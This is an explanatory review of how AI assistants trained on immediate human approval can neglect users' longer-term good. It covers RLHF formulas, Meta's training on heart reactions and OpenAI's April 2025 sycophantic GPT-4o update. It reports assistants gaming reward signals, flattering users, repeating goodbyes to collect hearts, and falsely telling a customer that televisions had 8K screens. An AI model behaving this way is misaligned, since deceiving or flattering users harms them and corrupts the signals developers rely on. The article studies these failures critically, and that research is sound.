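# AI assistants that answer the immediate request but neglect the user's longer-term good

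## How far ahead do the training signals of AI assistants look?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model (a program that generates text) that its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Much of this further training relies on people's judgements of the assistant's replies, usually made within minutes of reading them. Many of the matters users bring to assistants, such as a drinking habit, a bad job or a course of study, take far longer to settle. An assistant can therefore score well in training without leaving its users better off. Training experiments and trials with users provide evidence on whether this happens. Health services faced a similar problem long before, and their experience provides evidence on possible remedies.

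Suppose a user worries that her headaches mean a brain tumour, although a doctor has examined her and found nothing wrong. The worry returns every Sunday evening, and each time she describes the headache to an assistant and asks whether she should be concerned. The assistant tells her, accurately, that tumours are rare and that her doctor's findings are a good sign. She feels better and closes the window. The assistant has met her request, but it will have helped her only if the worry stops coming back or she becomes able to let it pass without asking anyone.

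Most requests have no such gap. Someone who wants to convert forty miles to kilometres or fix a bug in a script needs nothing more once the answer is right. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for assistants optimised for well-being, accepts that training on preferences works well wherever people can judge success at once. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) similarly describes success as the user leaving "having done what you came for". That is a good test for the script, but by the same test the worried user's visit also succeeded, even though she will be back for the same thing next Sunday.

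Psychiatrists have an explanation for why reassurance can relieve a worry but also prolong it. In exposure therapy for obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD), a patient faces a feared situation without the usual protective ritual and learns from seeing that nothing terrible follows. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that the patient has to stay uncertain long enough to notice that what happened differs from what she expected. An answer that ends the uncertainty immediately removes this chance to learn, and the relief encourages her to ask again. Relatives eventually tire of answering and clinicians set limits, but a chatbot will keep answering. Zaboski and colleagues offer this account as hypotheses, and nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI system weakens this kind of learning.

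Individual cases fit the account. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman in her mid-20s who over two years came to ask ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, what a partner meant by a message and whether a graduate school would admit her. She felt more confident in the short term but trusted her own judgement less in the long term, and she kept asking for admission predictions although they increased her distress. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), an exploratory study of online posts about OCD and AI, includes a post by someone who uses ChatGPT for reassurance and feels more anxious. In *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year record of one person's panic attacks and use of ChatGPT, the writer reports that an answer could be reassuring and still leave them wanting to check again. The same writer gradually came to recognise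 familiar symptoms more calmly, so returning to an assistant need not be a sign of harm. These cases involve only a few anxious people and do not establish how common the pattern is or that the assistant caused it.

### From paired replies to a trained assistant

The standard method for training on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the steps. Developers start with a model that has already learned from examples how to follow instructions. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Some developers instead collect ratings from 1 to 5 or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but rankings are more common for training, and developers often reduce finer scales to a simple choice between two replies.

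From many such labels the developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score predicting how people would judge it. The usual formula, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the reply the person chose, $y_r$ the reply the person rejected, and $r_\theta$ the score. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of half a point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 62%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Fitting adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r))$, which makes the labels people gave as probable as possible. The formula uses only the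 differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change its predictions.

In the last step the assistant writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity it maximises is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

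Here $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the assistant's probabilities for different replies diverge from the starting model's.

Developers need the penalty because the score is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what they care about, and a model optimised hard against it learns to exploit the cases where the two differ. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from clinical counselling, in which the reward model predicted which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. Over 200 training steps, the counselling model's score kept rising, while its result on a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations peaked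 at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. The share of its replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. This failure has little to do with the signal's time horizon, because a flawless reward model would prevent it and would still predict only which reply a psychologist prefers on reading it.

Commercial training combines several such scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop of prompt, replies, ratings and update, with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour and whether users like the reply. Baldo and colleagues note that automatic checks of the answer have become the standard reward for mathematics and code. Open-ended work such as counselling still depends on preference models, or on written criteria that another language model applies. Developers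 can collect both unit-test results and thumbs-up ratings without waiting to learn how the user fared later.

The formula for RLHF contains the prompt, the reply and the two versions of the model. It contains nothing about the user next week. An objective that did count her later state could look like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,u(s_t)\right]$$

In this sum, $s_t$ is the user's state in week $t$, for instance worried or at ease, $u(s_t)$ is how well she fares in that state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later weeks. A reply affects the sum through the states that follow it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same structure. When a thermostat trained this way switches the heating on, it changes the temperature in later minutes, and its training counts the reward from those minutes too.

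Lambert describes how RLHF simplifies that set-up. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the assistant's reply, and an episode usually consists of one prompt and one reply. Implementations set $\gamma$ to 1, but this gives full weight only to later words within the same reply. Training therefore treats the worried user's messages on two Sundays as unrelated, even though whether she writes next Sunday depends partly on what the assistant told her this Sunday.

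A reward is myopic if it ignores what happens after the reply or conversation it scores. Such a reward can still partly reflect later consequences, because a labeller who thinks ahead may prefer the reply that will serve the user better, and the reward model will learn that preference. But the preference is based on the labeller's forecast, which the training procedure never compares with what actually happened.

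### The next turn, the conversation and the user's life afterwards

Researchers use "long-term" for anything from two messages to several years. A training signal's horizon is how far into the future it accounts for consequences. The horizon can end at the next turn, at the end of the conversation, or at some point later in the user's life.

Lambert writes that preference labels normally concern only the reply to the final prompt, even when the labeller sees a long exchange. *MUSIC* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on longer exchanges, identifies this focus on the final turn as an obstacle to judging whole conversations. Tests of finished assistants can have the same limit. One case in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concerns a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone, has a medical appointment booked and wants reassurance rather than solutions.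 She says reassurance helps "for maybe twelve minutes". On a scale for holding back advice, language-model judges gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a 9.0 and its successor GPT-5 a 4.5. Keeping her company may well be the right thing to do, since the appointment is already made. But the scale measures how closely the reply followed her wish, not how she fares after the reassurance wears off.

A growing body of work trains assistants over whole conversations. The simplest way is to give one reward at the end, but Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* that this gives equal credit to a well-chosen question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake. They used the user's next message as evidence about the stretch of conversation just before it. Compared with training on the final reward alone, this raised average performance on customer-service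 and similar tasks by 5.9 percentage points in a smaller model and 10.2 in a larger one.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the worried user's case because its reward tracks a simulated user's state of mind. A program records the simulated user's emotional state and how clearly she thinks about her problem, and updates both after each reply. The method rewards a reply by the change in these states $h$ turns later, $r_{t+h}-r_t$, with more weight on comfort or on clear thinking depending on what the simulated user is ready for. This training raised the average of the two measures from 58.9 for the untrained model to 79.1. The best rival method, which rewarded only emotional improvement, reached 66.9.

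This is an advance on scoring replies one at a time, because a reply that unsettles the user now can earn credit for the insight it produces two turns later. But the conversations had at most ten turns, and looking two turns ahead worked best. With longer horizons, the measured effect of a reply became noisier and harder to separate from that of later replies. The "long-term user-state improvement" in the paper's abstract therefore means improvement by the end of a short chat. Baldo and colleagues also tried training over several turns, averaging the same preference score over up to four replies, but the assistant still learned to exploit it. Multi-turn methods can take the worried user from fear to calm by the tenth message, but they don't account for what happens next Sunday.

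Anderson and colleagues list durable outcomes that appear after the conversation, over days, weeks or longer, including less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Ratings from the conversation would be an adequate substitute for these outcomes if people who liked a reply also tended to fare better later.

Research on doctors' visits offers a comparison. *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes* (Holt, Mansell and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 318 British patients within a month of seeing their family doctor for back pain, with a follow-up three months later. How reassured patients felt by the visit explained 69% of the variation in their satisfaction with it, but between 1% and 8% of the variation in pain, disability, depression and anxiety at three months. Patients' ratings of how much better able to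 cope they felt after the visit had almost no correlation with any later outcome, the largest being −0.09.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because patients reported reassurance and satisfaction on the same questionnaire, which inflates the 69%. Reassurance also did not appear harmful overall, since patients who recalled more general statements that all would be well had slightly less pain at follow-up. But among patients at high psychological risk, those who recalled more of these statements were more depressed three months later. The study was observational, so it cannot establish causation, but it gives a reason to doubt that a satisfaction score collected around the time of the visit can stand in for a patient's later health.

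### Why later outcomes are missing from the data

Delay is the most obvious reason for relying on short-term training signals. A labeller can compare two replies in a minute, but the outcome of a conversation about alcohol may take months to appear, and the assistant may have changed by then. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year after launching it in May 2024, so an outcome measured three months after a conversation would often have applied to a version that the company had already replaced.

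The developer also has to learn the outcome. Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation changed what the user did or solved the problem behind it, because that requires following up. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a proposal for studying how users' judgements change, makes the same criticism of RLHF data, in which people judge the text when they receive it and nobody measures how well the advice worked once they acted on it. Silence is a poor guide to the outcome, because the worried user who stops writing may have recovered, given up on the assistant or taken her question to another one. Asking her directly would help, but many people do not answer. Even with their patients' consent, Holt and colleagues got back only 142 of 318 posted questionnaires at three months.

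Even if the developer does learn the outcome, it still has to decide which replies deserve the credit, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. In three months the worried user might have a dozen conversations with the assistant, each with several replies. She will also have talked to friends, slept well or badly, and perhaps seen her doctor again. If her worry ends in the ninth week, little in her record connects that to one sentence the assistant wrote in the fourth.

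Comparing two assistants is easier than attributing an outcome to a single reply, because a developer can randomly assign users to them and let other influences average out. But smaller effects take many more users to detect. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between recovery rates of 5% and 25% requires about 50 users in each group. Detecting the difference between 5% and 6% requires more than 8,000 in each group, all with known outcomes. The effect of one reply will usually be even smaller. Anderson and colleagues conclude that training tends to rely on plentiful signals, such as immediate approval.

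Some researchers and developers are trying to widen the training signal. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a model to predict several kinds of user behaviour at several set time horizons, whereas an earlier system predicted one positive reaction. User behaviour is not the same as wellbeing, but this kind of signal can at least include events after the reply. OpenAI announced a similar change in April 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Whether a longer view helps users depends on what the developer measures over that period.

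### A longer horizon on the same ratings

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the assistant can answer the worried user in one of two ways. A soothing reply repeats that she is almost certainly fine. A probing reply asks what she expects to happen if she leaves the question alone tonight, and how that turned out the last time she tried it. She rates the soothing reply 4.6 out of 5 and the probing reply 4.1. Each week, the worry has a 5% chance of ending if she gets the soothing reply and a 25% chance if she gets the probing one. She talks to the assistant once a week until the worry ends, then stops.

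Something that has the same probability $p$ of ending each week lasts an average of $1/p$ weeks. The expected total of her ratings is therefore the rating divided by $p$.

| | Soothing reply | Probing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for each conversation | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Chance that the worry ends in a given week | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expected conversations until it ends | 20 | 4 |
| Expected sum of ratings | 92 | 16.4 |
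| Chance that she is still worried after ten weeks | 60% | 6% |

A reward for each conversation favours the soothing reply by half a point. Summing the ratings over all her conversations seems more far-sighted, but it favours the soothing reply by more than five to one. Intermediate horizons fall in between; if each week counts for nine tenths of the one before, the soothing reply totals 31.7 and the alternative 12.6. The soothing reply gains because she gives ratings only when she has conversations, so a week in which she is well and has no reason to write adds nothing to the sum. An assistant that cures her in a month loses all the ratings she would have given afterwards.

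If she noticed the pattern and rated the soothing reply below 4.1, the reward for a single conversation would be higher for the probing reply. The sum of ratings across conversations would still be higher for the soothing reply, because twenty conversations at the lowest possible rating of 1 total 20, more than the 16.4 that the probing reply earns.

The result depends on where the rating scale puts zero. If the developer subtracts 5 from every rating, a perfect conversation counts as zero and anything less is negative. The totals become −8 for the soothing reply and −3.6 for the probing one, so the probing reply scores higher. Developers cannot tell from comparisons between replies which zero point is right, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same predictions for all of them. In training on single replies, the choice makes no difference, since it shifts both scores equally. But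 when a developer adds up scores over a varying number of conversations, whether another visit counts as a gain or a loss depends on the zero point.

Ranking the replies by how many weeks the user spends without the worry gives a different result from ranking them by her ratings. Over the first year, the soothing reply yields about 33 such weeks and the probing reply 48. This ranking assumes that she keeps talking to an assistant she likes a little less. If the probing questions drove her away after one evening, most of their advantage would be lost, and a soothing assistant that sometimes helped might serve her better.

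Companies do track visits. In its account of what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI does not say there that return visits are rewarded in training. Measured by return visits, the soothing assistant would look more successful than the probing one, with twenty visits a week from the worried user compared with four.

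## Does training on immediate approval make the help worse?

The worried user's ratings were hypothetical, but developers have trained real assistants on approval and recorded what else changed. Meta ran a live experiment on its own chatbot, and researchers at Princeton used simulated shoppers. OpenAI released a model trained partly on its users' approval, then withdrew it within days.

People's first impressions of a reply are biased toward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that a reply was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one. Even if the correct reply usually wins, training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a fixed habit in the assistant.

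### From a slight preference to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens. If training reached the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the assistant would give each reply with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving a reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. A smaller penalty weight $\beta$ makes training favour high-scoring replies more strongly.

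Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some possible replies agree with her and the others correct her. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply has the same score, and every correcting reply scores lower by $\Delta$. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the trained assistant agrees with probability $p^*$, where

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

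Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing replies score half a point higher, which means that 62% of raters would prefer them. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained assistant agrees 54% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it agrees 98% of the time, even though 38% of raters would prefer a reply that doesn't agree.

By the same formula, training makes the assistant agree less if correcting replies score higher, and it has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Because real scores vary among agreeing replies and among correcting ones, the effect also depends on how hard the developer optimises. Under light optimisation, the average scores determine whether agreement rises or falls, but under heavy optimisation a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even where correction scores better on average. In experiments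 across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps were common and shifted the assistant's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

The algebra applies to any feature of a reply that raters like a little too much. At Meta, one such feature was saying goodbye.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts as a training signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, but they still preferred hearts to thumbs-up or thumbs-down, partly because hearts best predicted retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference was associated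 with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

The link between hearts and staying is weak. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds mean a 52% chance. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, so no realistic change to the assistant would produce such a difference. People who already enjoy the chatbot will also tend both to give hearts and to come back, and if that explains the link, getting more hearts from them would not make them stay. Even a true effect on retention would show only that users returned, as the worried user does every Sunday, and not that they benefited.

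To turn hearts into a reward, the Meta team trained a model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received hearts, to predict the probability that a reply would get one. The model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts after each version went live. But it was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

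The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
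| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety-test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training increased the rate of hearts, as intended, but the absolute change was small. A 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from under 1% to about 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

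Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the larger loss, 0.25 points, means that annotators would prefer the reply from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a real but moderate difference. The annotators were also making an immediate judgement, so the experiment shows users' approval diverging from annotators'. It did not measure whether anyone's problem got better.

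The changes in behaviour are more informative than the scores. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. So the heavily trained version learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. When a user typed gibberish or "ok", it could repeat its goodbye turn after turn.

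Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original. In one comparison, a user says their day is going badly. The original reply offers to listen and ends by asking what is on their mind. The higher-scoring reply adds that tough times are temporary and lists some resources, but does not end with a question. The resources may be useful, but an assistant that asks fewer questions learns less about the problem. In the invented example, the reply that helped the worried user consisted of questions.

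Training on hearts led the assistant to repeat its goodbyes, because hearts happened to cluster at the ends of conversations. This is nearly the opposite of what critics of approval-based training often expect, which is an assistant that keeps people talking. The bad habit an assistant learns depends on what else tends to occur alongside the approval signal. The team found that adjusting the weights limited the problem, since the version with a weight of 0.1 did not repeat its goodbyes. It also suggested counting hearts only when a response had a high helpfulness score.

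### Rating advice before and after the outcome

An assistant can also win approval by changing what the user expects to happen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a basic weakness of asking people to judge advice before they have acted on it. Their rating is then partly a prediction of how the advice will turn out, and much of the information behind that prediction came from the assistant.

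They express the difference as two ways of valuing the same conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television has an 8K screen, and $z$ is what the user took away from the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is how well she can expect to do if she acts on $z$. Foresight value averages $U$ over $b$, her own beliefs after the conversation. Hindsight value averages $U$ over $P$, the beliefs of a simulator that the assistant's reply has not influenced. The reply affects what she does in both cases, but the assistant can raise only the foresight value by making her too optimistic about the result.

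To test this, Liang and colleagues built three advisers, for shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared pairs of conversations. The team collected 10,000 of these preference comparisons to train each adviser.

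The true utility of a conversation depended on the customer's purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scored 0.8.

Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell. In the shopping task, utility ended below zero, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. When a customer asked for an 8K television and none was available, the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions were 8K. Utility also fell as ratings rose for the assistants that advised on restaurants and courses.

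The remedy was to show the simulated customer the outcome, such as whether the television she bought met her requirement, before asking for her judgement. With only this limited information, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and the assistant trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions had an 8K screen. The simulator does not need to be perfect. An inaccurate one may give the assistant poor guidance, but the assistant still gains nothing by misleading the customer, because what it tells her does not change how the simulator assesses the products.

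The team then tested the two shopping assistants on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about features or prices, received replies that one of the assistants had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service right away. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the team counted a return as regret.

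| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served its customers far better. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, customers' initial satisfaction was not significantly correlated with how well they had actually done.

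These results come from old and small models, Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A language model simulated the customers during training, so no human ratings were used. People may be harder to fool than the simulated customers, though the participants' ratings suggest that they too noticed little until they learned the outcome. Deception was also unusually likely to succeed in the shop, because the assistant knew every feature and the customer had no other way to check.

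The help these advisers gave was also much simpler than help with a lasting problem. A single hidden fact decided whether a purchase was good, and revealing it took only a moment. The worried user hears nothing false, since brain tumours are rare. A simulator could fault the soothing reply only by predicting how she will feel next Sunday and what she will do about it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a simulator may not capture situations with many stages.

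### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example is the update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

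The company's test results had supported release. OpenAI gives candidate models to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired replies, and how much they use the product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in these tests. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

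Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users too much. Members opened a chat channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a sycophancy test, so the team had only its impression, while the numbers were favourable. OpenAI later wrote that it had launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this "was the wrong call".

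OpenAI's update introduced a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Shapira and colleagues' formula would predict this kind of shift. If the primary reward scores correction higher than agreement and the thumbs-based reward does the opposite, changing their relative weights can reverse the sign of $\Delta$.

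OpenAI's update changed several things at once, though, so it is not a clean experiment. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the standing instructions the update launched with "had unintended behavior effects". Some of the flattery may therefore have come from those instructions rather than from training.

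The short-term feedback that OpenAI publicly blamed explains why HH, the more sycophantic version, did well on thumbs ratings, but not why it also did well on daily return. Daily return covers a longer period than a click on a reply. As in the worried user's case, the longer horizon did not correct the error, because the company was still measuring how much people wanted the product.

The problem began before the April update. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from March. Chief executive Sam Altman had complained that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and he included GG among them. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) trace the cause back to how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT was asking users millions of times a day to choose between two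 replies, and OpenAI used a distillation of their choices to train the model. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' replies and pick the better one. The number of daily ChatGPT users also rose sharply. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. These are recollections by unnamed employees, and tests of science and reasoning don't measure how well an assistant handles personal problems. But if the recollections are accurate, the training made people like the model much more without making it noticeably more capable.

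Later models are less sycophantic, at least by their developers' measures. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when live tests look good. It also scored replies for sycophancy while training GPT-5, released in August 2025, and used the score as a reward signal. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a benchmark listing, records a 69% fall in sycophantic replies among free users and a 75% fall among paying users. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of developers' announcements.

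More recent rules go beyond flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult conversations testing for emotional reliance among teenagers.

OpenAI has remained under commercial pressure to please users. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later announced it would retire the model in February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). In December 2025, Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI said it balanced user feedback with expert review and safety systems, and had adjusted training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

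Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant. A lower sycophancy score is therefore good news for the user with the cereal café, but it is much weaker evidence that an assistant will serve the user with the headaches well. Telling her calmly and accurately that her doctor found nothing wrong is not sycophantic, so an assistant could pass every sycophancy test and still give her the same reassurance each week.

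### Advice about a quarrel

The Meta and GPT-4o evidence shows which replies users approve of, but not how those replies affect them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured both in the same people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They studied personal conflicts, in which someone may want to hear that they are right when they need to hear that they should apologise.

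In a study of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who is at fault. When readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers assigned each person to an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Afterwards, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

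Participants who had talked to the agreeable assistant felt about one point (25%) more certain that they were in the right. They were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated its replies almost half a point higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where forum readers had found them at fault. The effects were larger, with willingness to repair the relationship falling by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Making the tone of the replies warm and human instead of neutral did not significantly change participants' judgements. Telling participants that the replies came from a person did not either, although they then rated the replies more highly. When participants wrote to the other person in the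 conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable advice.

A likely reason is that the agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. As with the loss of questions in Meta's experiment, the more popular reply left out something the user might have needed to think about.

Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, so the study does not show how either compares with a neutral conversation or no advice. Disapproving replies may account for part of the difference by making people more apologetic and less satisfied. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Some participants in the live chats may also have been in the right, in which case being more willing to apologise would not be an improvement. The imagined disputes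 avoid this problem but are less realistic.

Willingness to repair a conflict is also measured at the end of one conversation. It is closer to a durable outcome than a rating of the reply because it concerns what the person will do next, but people do not always act on their intentions. Trials that follow users for a month can test whether such effects last. Cheng and colleagues did not train any model on their participants' ratings, so the experiments establish a bias that training could amplify but do not show that training has amplified it.

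### How much of today's behaviour this explains

The experiments show that training for approval can make an assistant more popular but worse at something else that matters. Meta observed this with real users, and Liang and colleagues observed it with a measured outcome. How much such training explains the behavior of current assistants is a separate question.

The most direct evidence suggests that training on immediate approval plays a smaller role than researchers have usually assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three openly documented models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training: general training on text, supervised training on examples of good replies, and then training on preferences. They tested every copy for giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions,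 and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice.

Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised training, when the models' sycophancy scores were at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in others. On the advice test, the large increase came from supervised training, which raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%.

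Training on approval may not fully explain why models agree with users. After preference training, the model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time. After a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check, that rose to 94%. Rewarding correct answers evidently does not ensure that a model will answer independently of the user's opinion when a question has no checkable answer.

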